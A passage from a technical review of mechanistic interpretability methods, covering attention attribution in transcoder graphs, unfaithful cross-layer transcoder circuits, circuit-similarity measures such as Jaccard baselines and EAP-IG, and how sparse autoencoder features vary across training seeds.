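Here $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the activation and decoder vector of a query-side feature, $b_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a key-side feature, and $W_{QK}$ holds the head's weights for matching queries to keys. If the query-side activation is 2, the key-side activation is 3, and the head's weights give the pair a match of 0.5, the pair adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the score.

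A researcher also needs to know which heads to examine. Two transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of routes between them grows exponentially with the distance. At each layer, an effect can go through any one head or stay in the residual stream, so with ten heads per layer there are 11⁵ routes, or about 160,000, across five layers at a single position.

Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then crosses one attention layer, so they can calculate how much each head contributes to it. But edges through an MLP are no longer linear, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve. The team also tried two methods that handle attention separately, but errors built up across the layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

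For the Aunt Sally prompt, the researchers found that the model repeats "Sally" in two steps. First, some heads carry information from "Aunt" to the first "Sally", where a feature marks the word as the name of an aunt or uncle. Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, particularly those of aunts and uncles, and copy "Sally" to the output. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature in the key-side input of these later heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

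The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads compensate when others stop attending, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit. A test that freezes attention can therefore make a few heads look more important than they are when the model runs normally.

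The method also partly explains how the model answers the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II. The relevant heads attend to a "correct answer" feature on the text of option B. The researchers suppressed this feature on B and added it to a wrong option, and they report that the results supported this mechanism. But they couldn't work out how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

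A transcoder graph would also have missed how Claude 3.5 Haiku checks the colour of a banana. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of attention heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another set does so when they clash. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Both sets of heads draw on similar banana features, so a graph that doesn't separate the heads can't explain the different answers. When the researchers replaced a yellow feature with a red one in the input to these heads on the "yellow" prompt, the answer changed to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18+5=23.

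These results address much, but not all, of the objection about frozen attention. Softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of the others, so a head may attend to a word because the other words scored low, and no automatic method can yet find the important negative effects. The analysis also omits some of the information about token positions that heads use. The evidence consists of selected examples, without tests like the 20-prompt ones used for the original graphs.

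### Circuits that skip a step

Cross-layer transcoders have a problem of their own, because the design that shortens their circuits can also remove real steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a toy model whose circuit the researchers wrote by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first MLP layer compares the inputs within each pair:

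$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1) \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1) \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, then $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. If only one pair differs, the sum is 1 and $i$ is 0. The second layer depends on the first layer's results, so the true circuit has two steps.

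A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features ever fired. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table, reading the four inputs and writing the final answer directly to the second layer's output. A per-layer transcoder's first-layer features can write only to the first layer's output, so it couldn't do this, and it learned the real second step.

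We can see the difference by erasing $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ before the second layer reads them. In the toy model, $i$ becomes $\text{ReLU}(0-1) = 0$, but in the cross-layer transcoder $i$ keeps its old value, because the features that produce it read only the original inputs.

The usual training loss encourages this shortcut because it penalises a feature according to the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one vector. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joint length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features with one such vector each have a total length of 4. TopK doesn't penalise extra decoder vectors at all. Both methods therefore usually favour reusing an early feature over activating a new one in a later layer, even if the model computes something new there.

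The evidence from language models is less direct. The researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions to the top logit came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, but with per-layer transcoders they were spread fairly evenly across layers.

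The two kinds of transcoder also produced different graphs of how Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs combine with features for words like "sell" and "sale". The cross-layer graph looks like pure memorisation, with most paths going straight from the first two layers to the output.

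The verb features seem to be real. They fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in an invented licence. Still, the researchers accept that they don't know the true circuit and that the cross-layer account could be right. The two sets of transcoders for Gemma also came from different teams, so they may differ in more than their design.

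In Zhuo and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder, a large share of the active features are in the early layers, which fits the claim that early features are especially useful. But the number of active features still peaks in the middle of the model, so early features don't replace most of the later ones, at least in this transcoder.

In the online discussion of the argument, one reader asked whether a missing step matters if the transcoder always gives the right output. Another cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on values other than +1 and −1. The researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can give the same output for every input and still be different, and that a circuit is supposed to show which one the model uses. The missing step matters to anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour by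 intervening inside it, because the two methods break in different places.

The researchers think the most promising fix is to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, so that writing to four layers carries the same penalty as using four features. They hadn't tested it, but a commenter who tried a similar penalty on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged the risk. Their per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph hides this. Until there is a tested fix, it makes sense to compare a cross-layer circuit with a per-layer one before concluding that the model does something in a single step.

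### Features that switch on or off

An attribution graph also relies on the assumption that the same features stay active after an intervention. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested this assumption on TopK sparse autoencoders.

Suppose TopK keeps two features, and the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second score slightly, to 2.8, the third feature overtakes it, so the second feature's activation falls from 3 to 0 and the third's jumps from 0 to 2.9. The standard graph predicts that the second activation falls only to 2.8 and the third stays at 0, so it misses nearly all of the change.

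Li used five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, each pair covering two neighbouring layers. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for about three quarters or more of the squared change in activations.

Li's remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to the score of every feature, including inactive ones, then reapplies TopK. The result is exact if the part of the model between the two SAEs responds linearly to the intervention. The table gives the errors for one pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, relative to the size of the true change in the first row and in logits in the second.

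| | Standard graph | Margin graph | Predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error in the next layer's activations | 0.739 | 0.121 | 1 |
| Mean error in the effect on subject-verb agreement | 0.146 | 0.285 | 0.237 |

Reselecting the active features greatly improved the predicted activations but made the prediction of the model's behaviour worse than assuming no effect. Li traces the worse prediction to the SAE's reconstruction error. The features that switch on or off produce a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the one that occurs in the model. Normally the reconstruction error changes at the same time and cancels the excess, but the agreement test kept the error fixed. Many of these switches therefore seem to reflect the SAE's cutoff more than a change in what the model is doing.

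The same problem affects longer paths. To predict the effect of an intervention two layers later, Li first converted the predicted change in the middle layer's features back into an activation vector. The error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. A direct calculation through the residual stream, which keeps what the features miss, had an error of 0.053.

All of Li's experiments use SAEs, so applying the results to transcoders is an inference. The inference is fairly strong for TopK transcoders, which have the same kind of cutoff. JumpReLU features also jump when they cross their thresholds, but one turning on doesn't force another off, and Li didn't measure any. With one pair of ReLU SAEs, which have no such jump, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. A transcoder also replaces only the MLP and leaves the rest of the residual stream alone, which might reduce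 the effect. However, the feature-to-feature test by Ameisen and colleagues covers only features already in the graph, so its correlation of 0.72 doesn't apply to features that an intervention switches on.

For a single intervention, a researcher can avoid the problem by rerunning the model and recording the true activations. In Li's timings on an A100 GPU, this was also faster than building the margin graph.

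### Using neurons instead

Many of these problems arise because a trained dictionary replaces part of the model. A circuit made of the model's own neurons needs no dictionary, so it has no reconstruction error and every node is part of the model. The usual objection is that neuron circuits are too large. In Marks and colleagues' agreement experiment, they needed many more nodes than feature circuits did. On Ameisen and colleagues' measures of reconstruction and interpretability, both kinds of transcoder also did substantially better than a baseline that kept only neurons above a set activation.

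Arora and colleagues challenge this objection in *Language model circuits are sparse in the neuron basis*, finding neuron circuits about the same size as feature circuits. A method that selects neurons badly needs more of them, so the large neuron circuits in earlier comparisons may partly reflect the selection method.

If neuron circuits can be as small as transcoder circuits, the main argument for transcoders is that their features are easier to understand. A polysemantic neuron is hard to interpret even in a small circuit. A neuron circuit is still a useful check on a feature circuit for the same task, because it can't contain errors from training a dictionary.

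## Deciding when two circuits count as the same

Whether two circuits count as the same depends on what has to match. They can match in their answers, in their nodes and edges, in the jobs their parts do, or in the algorithm those parts carry out together. For example, if the circuits found for a task at two checkpoints of a model have only half their heads in common, their nodes differ, but they may still carry out the same algorithm.

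### Four kinds of agreement

| Agreement in | What has to match | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Answers on the task | Task score, or share of prompts with the same answer |
| Structure | Nodes and edges | Jaccard similarity |
| Function | The types of part | Tests of what each head does |
| Algorithm | The steps and how they connect | Path patching between groups of heads |

Behaviour is the easiest to compare, but two circuits with the same average score can behave differently. If each gets 80% of prompts right but they never fail on the same prompt, both are right on only 60% of prompts. Comparing answers prompt by prompt is safer.

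In the IOI task, a circuit's function and algorithm can stay the same while its structure changes. Suppose the circuit has ten heads at one checkpoint, and by a later checkpoint four new heads have replaced four of the originals. The two circuits share 6 of 14 heads, a Jaccard similarity of 0.43, but both carry out every step, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one. Something similar happens in Pythia-160M, where head 6 in layer 4 acts as a name mover for part of training and then stops. Tigges and colleagues found that the algorithm stayed the same through such changes.

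To measure function, they scored each head on how strongly it behaved like each type of head, such as a name mover or an induction head. They counted a head only if it scored above 10% on the test for its type and ablating it lowered the logit difference.

They used path patching to measure how much each step of the algorithm depends on the expected heads. Suppose ablating every earlier head's effect on the name movers lowers the logit difference by 2.5, and ablating only the effect of the heads that should steer them lowers it by 1.5. The expected heads then account for 60% of that step. If the figure stays near 60% at later checkpoints, the step is still there, even if different heads perform it.

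Heads of the same type can also have different roles in an algorithm. Copy-suppression heads lower the logits of words that have already appeared. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, they lower the logit of the correct name, which makes the model less likely to answer correctly. In the Pythia models, they lower the logit of the wrong name, which makes a correct answer more likely.

### Why head numbers mean nothing across model sizes

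A head keeps its number across checkpoints of the same model, but heads with the same number in models of different sizes do not correspond. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary because the layer adds up their outputs, so renumbering them would leave the model unchanged. Even in two models of the same size, there is no reason to expect a name mover head in the same position if the models started from different seeds.

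Heads in models of different sizes can't be matched one to one, even by relative depth. Pythia-160M has 12 layers of 12 heads, Pythia-410M has 24 layers of 16, and Pythia-1B has 16 layers of 8, so the largest of the three has the fewest heads. Structural overlap is therefore suited to comparing checkpoints of the same model, while comparisons between sizes have to use behaviour, function and algorithm.

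### What a Jaccard score is worth

Two 50-node circuits that share half their nodes have 25 in common and 75 distinct nodes in total, so their Jaccard similarity is 25/75, or 0.33. Whether that is low depends on the score expected by chance. A model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, or 156 nodes. Two random sets of 50 would share about 16 nodes (50 × 50/156), for a score of about 0.19.

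More generally, if both circuits contain a fraction $p$ of the nodes, random choice gives about

$$J_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{p}{2-p}$$

This baseline is 0.05 for circuits with a tenth of the nodes and 0.33 for circuits with half of them, so raw scores for circuits of different sizes aren't comparable. Unequal sizes also limit the score. If a circuit of 20 nodes lies entirely inside one of 50, their similarity is only 0.4. Reporting that the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one would be more informative.

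### Finding component circuits with EAP-IG

A Jaccard score also depends on the method that found the circuits. Scoring an edge exactly means patching it and rerunning the model. Pythia-160M has about 11,500 edges, so on 100 prompts this would take more than a million runs. Most researchers who need many component circuits instead use an approximation called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG).

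Its predecessor, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient. For a component $c$ with activation $a_c$, a normal prompt $x$, a corrupted prompt $x'$ and a task score $L$, the estimate is

$$\hat{e}_c = \left(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\right) \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

The estimated effect of a patch is the change it would make to an activation, multiplied by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation. For an edge, the activation change comes from the output of the component that writes and the gradient from the input of the component that reads. A few passes through the model give estimates for every edge.

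The estimate fails where the score is flat. Suppose $L = 1 - (1-a)^2$, with $a = 1$ on the normal prompt and $a = 0$ on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the score from 1 to 0, but the slope at $a = 1$ is zero, so EAP assigns the component zero importance.

EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use $m = 5$ points, evenly spaced on the straight line from the corrupted prompt's token embeddings to the normal prompt's:

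$$\hat{e}_c^{\text{IG}} = \left(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\right) \cdot \frac{g_0 + g_1 + \dots + g_{m-1}}{m}$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient of the score with respect to $a_c$ at a fraction $k/m$ of the way along the line. If the activation in the example changes linearly with the embeddings, the gradients at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 are 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. Their average is 1.2, so the estimate is −1.2, close to the true effect of −1.

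The researcher then averages the scores over prompts and decides how many edges to keep. Tigges and colleagues add the highest-scoring edges until the circuit reaches at least 80% of the model's performance. With any such cutoff, a small change in scores can change the circuit, because an edge that is barely included with one set of prompts may be left out with another.

### How much the circuit moves with the prompts and settings

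Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for EAP and several versions of EAP-IG. They used the IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

Some of the variation comes from the model itself. Patching every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, showed that the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise too.

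They then searched for circuits again on altered sets of prompts. In the bootstrap version, they drew 100 new sets from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared twice and others not at all. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| What changed | Mean Jaccard similarity of edges | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
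| Bootstrap resample of the prompts | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

These figures are averages over models and tasks. Méloux and colleagues take them to mean that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than the individual edges are to sampling. But new sets of prompts should vary about as much as resamples of the same size, so the gap between 0.56 and 0.79 is hard to explain. The paraphrase average also leaves out subject-verb agreement because they did not paraphrase that task's prompts.

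Settings mattered even more in some cases. Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of scoring method, averaging method and ablation for the instruction-tuned Llama model. On the greater-than task, six of the seven circuits disagreed with the model about equally often (an error of 0.19 or 0.20), but one of those six had almost no edges in common with the most typical circuit (a similarity of 0.09).

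The IOI results from the same comparison are weaker evidence. Those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they were poor circuits. Instability is also exaggerated when circuits are very small, since two seven-edge circuits that share six edges score only 6/8, or 0.75.

That would already fall below the threshold Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest, which is a mean similarity of at least 0.8 over 100 or more bootstrap resamples. They don't claim that 0.8 is a principled threshold. They also found more variation in the two Llama models than in GPT-2 small, so a researcher can't assume that the noise measured in one model applies to another.

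### Stable across examples or specific to the task

Li and Subramani looked for the same kind of variation between individual prompts. They studied six tasks, including addition, IOI and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 prompts per task and defined each prompt's circuit as the top 10% of nodes by EAP-IG score. They defined the task's circuit as the nodes that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits.

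They asked how much of each prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, and whether the task's circuit was specific to that task. To test specificity, they ablated a task's own circuit, then the circuits of the other five tasks, and compared the drops in accuracy.

When the nodes were attention heads and MLP layers, the task circuit contained a median of 88.6% of a prompt's circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. When the nodes were single MLP neurons, the median overlap was 3.9%, and ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's.

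The MLP layers account for much of the similarity between circuits for different tasks. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP layers and 208 attention heads. Its component circuits have about 24 nodes, nearly all of them MLPs. Two random sets of 23 of the 26 MLPs would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.79, compared with 0.05 for random sets of 23 from all the nodes. The similarities of 0.62 to 1.00 between different tasks in the Gemma models are therefore not far from what random sets of MLPs would have. In the Llama and Qwen models, though, more than half of the nodes are usually heads, and the component circuits weren't specific to a task there either.

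This complicates earlier claims that tasks whose circuits share parts also share an algorithm. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, cited by Li and Subramani, found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's IOI circuit are also used in a task about the colours of objects. These heads may carry out a common algorithm, or almost any task may need them.

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with features from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. Here the damage is expressed as a percentage of the model's normal accuracy.

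| Nodes in the circuit | Share of a prompt's circuit in the task's circuit | Extra damage from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 91 to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits but had about a tenth as many nodes. Most of their advantage in stability came from addition, where the overlap was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Li and Subramani also tried dictionaries four times as wide on three tasks, and the circuits were no more stable. They tested SAE features in one model, and transcoder features might behave differently.

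A circuit that keeps only the nodes common to many prompts can leave out the features that determine the model's answer. In the IOI feature circuit, Li and Subramani ablated all 256 features that recurred across prompts, and the model's accuracy stayed at 100%. But when they ablated each prompt's own top features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt. It therefore makes sense to compare feature circuits between two checkpoints on the same prompts, one prompt at a time.

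The method used to find a circuit can affect the result more than the task does. Li and Subramani also used relevance patching, which modifies how the gradient passes back through the model. For the same task, its component circuits had a similarity of only 0.23 to those from EAP-IG, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average similarity of 0.56. Circuits from two papers may therefore differ because of the methods used to find them rather than because of the models.

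Stability across prompts can also change during training. In OLMo-2-1B, Li and Subramani counted only components that appeared in at least 95% of prompt circuits. These components made up 44 to 67% of a prompt's circuit during the first 32 billion training tokens, but no more than 26% on any task for most of the later training. On several tasks the model was still close to guessing for most of that time, so it is unclear how much the decline reflects changes in a working circuit.

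### Different edges, same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the new edges that appear in a circuit when only the prompts change do anything different from the old ones. They used a task in which the model only has to copy a word. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target word.

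The researchers varied how common the words were in Pythia's training text, using four frequency bands and a control that sampled words by their frequency. For each of these five conditions, they drew three separate sets of words and prompts. They searched for a circuit in five Pythia models with each set, which gave 75 component circuits. They used ACDC, which goes through the edges and removes each one if doing so barely changes the model's output probabilities.

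The last column of the table gives the similarity of random edge sets of the same size, from the formula above.

| Model | Edges kept | Same condition, new prompts | Different conditions | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.05 |
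| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.01 |

In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits for copying rare and common words have a similarity of 0.366, but new prompts from the same band also give a similarity of only 0.385. The score of 0.366 alone therefore doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words with different circuits. The extra difference between conditions is tiny, though statistically reliable in every model. The table also shows that raw scores are misleading across model sizes. As the models grow, overlap falls from 0.795 to 0.385, but it rises from about 4 times the random level to about 27 times.

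Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differing edges had different functions. They started with the edges that all five conditions shared, added those found in only one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the gain transferred. In Pythia-70M, which could barely do the task, 81% transferred, and in the other models at least 93% did.

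Circuits from different draws of the same condition were also interchangeable. A circuit tested on another draw's prompts reached 99% to 102% of its accuracy on its own draw's test prompts. In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. When the researchers replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value on a prompt from another band, the output of these four models followed the replacement at least 94% of the time.

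One functional difference was that, in Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contained most of the edges of the others. The asymmetry did not appear in a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, although the circuits there again differed in structure and worked across bands.

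A test that finds no difference between two circuits is only informative if it can detect a difference when one exists. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablation had already confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the test detected the difference in both structure and function.

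The results depend on keeping only the edges in the circuit. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of a selected head or MLP, including those outside the circuit. For the edges shared by all conditions, this more lenient test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which would have made an incomplete circuit look almost faithful. Accuracy also depends on the method used to find the circuit. At the same number of edges, EAP-IG's circuits for Pythia-1.4B got 2% of prompts right, compared with 88% for ACDC's, perhaps because EAP-IG scores each edge separately and can leave the selected edges disconnected.

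All 75 are component circuits, so the study can't rule out differences in the features inside a head or an MLP. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues, who found that the same name-mover head carried different internal signals on different IOI templates while keeping its general role. Two component circuits with the same nodes could therefore correspond to different feature circuits.

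### Prompt variation as a noise floor

These results suggest that a difference between the circuits of two checkpoints or two model sizes should count only if it is larger than the difference between circuits found with different samples of prompts on one model.

To apply the noise floor to checkpoints, a researcher would draw several sets of prompts, run the same finder with the same settings on each set at both checkpoints, and measure how similar the circuits are within each checkpoint and between the two. Suppose the mean similarity is 0.60 within the earlier checkpoint and 0.50 within the later one. A similarity of 0.54 between the checkpoints would not be a sign of change, but a similarity of 0.30 would. Each checkpoint needs its own floor because the noise can change during training.

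The same rule applies to measures of function and algorithm across model sizes. If the expected heads account for 60% of a step in one model and 52% in another, but the figure ranges from 50 to 65% across prompt samples in either model, the two models don't differ on that step. Feature circuits need another floor, which is how much the circuit changes when the dictionary is retrained with only its random seed changed.

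A structural difference above the floor doesn't prove that the model has changed its method, since the circuits in Bayat Makou and colleagues' conditions differed reliably but performed the same function. To test for a change between checkpoints, a researcher can keep only the earlier circuit's edges in the later model. If the later model does the task about as well with those edges as with its own circuit, the earlier method still works, and the new edges may just be another way of representing it.

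## How much a circuit changes when only the dictionary is retrained

Researchers comparing feature circuits at two checkpoints normally train a transcoder for each one, because further training changes the MLP layers and the first checkpoint's transcoder may fit the second badly. Using one dictionary for separately trained models is even harder. The forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that sparse autoencoders failed badly when moved unchanged between nine copies of Pythia-70M, each trained from a different seed.

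If circuits from two models differ, either the models or their dictionaries could be the reason. Retraining the dictionary with a different random seed on an unchanged model shows how much of the difference the dictionary alone can produce.

### Matching features between dictionaries

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one dictionary need not correspond to feature 12 in another. To match features across dictionaries, researchers compare their vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

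In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) ran this algorithm twice, once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is much closer than chance in 768 dimensions, where two random vectors typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero.

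One-to-one matching can miss the correspondence between dictionaries when a feature splits. Suppose one dictionary has a general feature for colour words, and the other has separate features for red, green and blue, with decoder vectors at right angles. If the general vector is an equal mix of the three, its similarity to each is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. That is too low to count as a match, even though the three features together can reproduce the general one exactly. With only two specific features, the similarity would be about 0.71, so one of them would match and the other would be left unmatched.

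Letting several features share a partner would help in the second case but not in the first. In practice it makes little difference. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) matched features with and without sharing, and the resulting sets of matched features had a Jaccard similarity of 0.98.

### Sparse autoencoders from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for each SAE, so only the dictionary seed differed. Two of these SAEs shared 42% of their features. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%.

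If two circuits of equal size shared 30% of their nodes, their Jaccard similarity would be only 0.18, even though they described the same model. Real circuits might overlap somewhat more, because they aren't random samples from the dictionary. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the features that fired most often tended to have matching features under every seed, while the rarest tended to have none, with some exceptions.

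The share of an SAE's features that appeared under no other seed fell only slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine seeds, it was still about 35%. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match under another seed had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on fragments inside longer words. Even if every node in a circuit has a clear label, a researcher therefore can't assume that the same nodes would appear after retraining the dictionary.

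SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their features when they were wider or had more active features per token. Longer training increased this fraction. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more of their features than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies of this type of ReLU SAE on GPT-2 found more than 90% of features in common, but they used smaller dictionaries.

A dictionary can have low reconstruction error before its features have stabilized. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference's at 5 million tokens and nearly as good at 50 million. If the dictionaries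 for two checkpoints are trained on too little data, the checkpoints could therefore seem to have very different features even when reconstruction error is low.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they propose that models have a fixed set of basic features and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. They tested this by changing the width and training data of SAEs rather than the seed. About 70% of the features in SAEs of width 4,096 had matches in every larger SAE, up to a width of 131,072. Some general features that disappeared through splitting came back at larger widths.

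This is compatible with the finding that wider SAEs share a smaller fraction of their features. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the largest dictionary, so a core of common features could persist while most of a wide dictionary varies. Peng and colleagues studied models that turn a whole text into a single vector, so their result may not apply to the layers of a model that predicts the next token.

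### What recurs when single features do not

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each feature comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 features and a different dictionary seed. For a feature $i$ in one of them, the reappearance rate is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a matching feature}}{95}$$

Two features match here if their decoder similarity is at least 0.7. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of the other SAEs. This average isn't comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which also required the encoder vectors to match and came from a wider dictionary on another model.

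The unstable features mattered less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this difference, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the stable ones still did far more damage. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling, such as "wr" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles.

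With more training, the share of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, yet automatic labelling could still give the features high scores. Labelling therefore can't replace the useful check of whether features reappear when the SAE is retrained.

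Although the unstable features rarely came back one by one, as a group they covered much the same directions under every seed. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one dictionary has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has features along

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,\,2,\,-1) \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,\,-1,\,2) \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,\,2,\,2)$$

No vector in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any vector in the other, so the matching test finds no matches, even though both sets span the same space.

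Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial data. They created 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 whose directions all lay in one plane, then trained SAEs on sums of these features. The 80 unrelated features reappeared under almost every seed, while the 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of about 0.25.

This explains how seed dependence can arise, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. The shared region is also large. By their measure, the unstable features still covered about 60% as many dimensions as the whole residual stream, so we learn little about any particular step in a circuit from finding that two dictionaries agree on this region.

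### Transcoder features that match single neurons

The results so far in this section come from SAEs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* repeats the seed comparison with transcoders, on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Many of the features that recur across seeds are close copies of the model's neurons.

To identify these copies, the researchers first had to give each neuron an encoder vector. Gemma 3 has gated MLP layers, in which a neuron reads its input twice and multiplies the results:

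$$a = \sigma(g)\,u \qquad\qquad g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x \qquad\qquad u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$$

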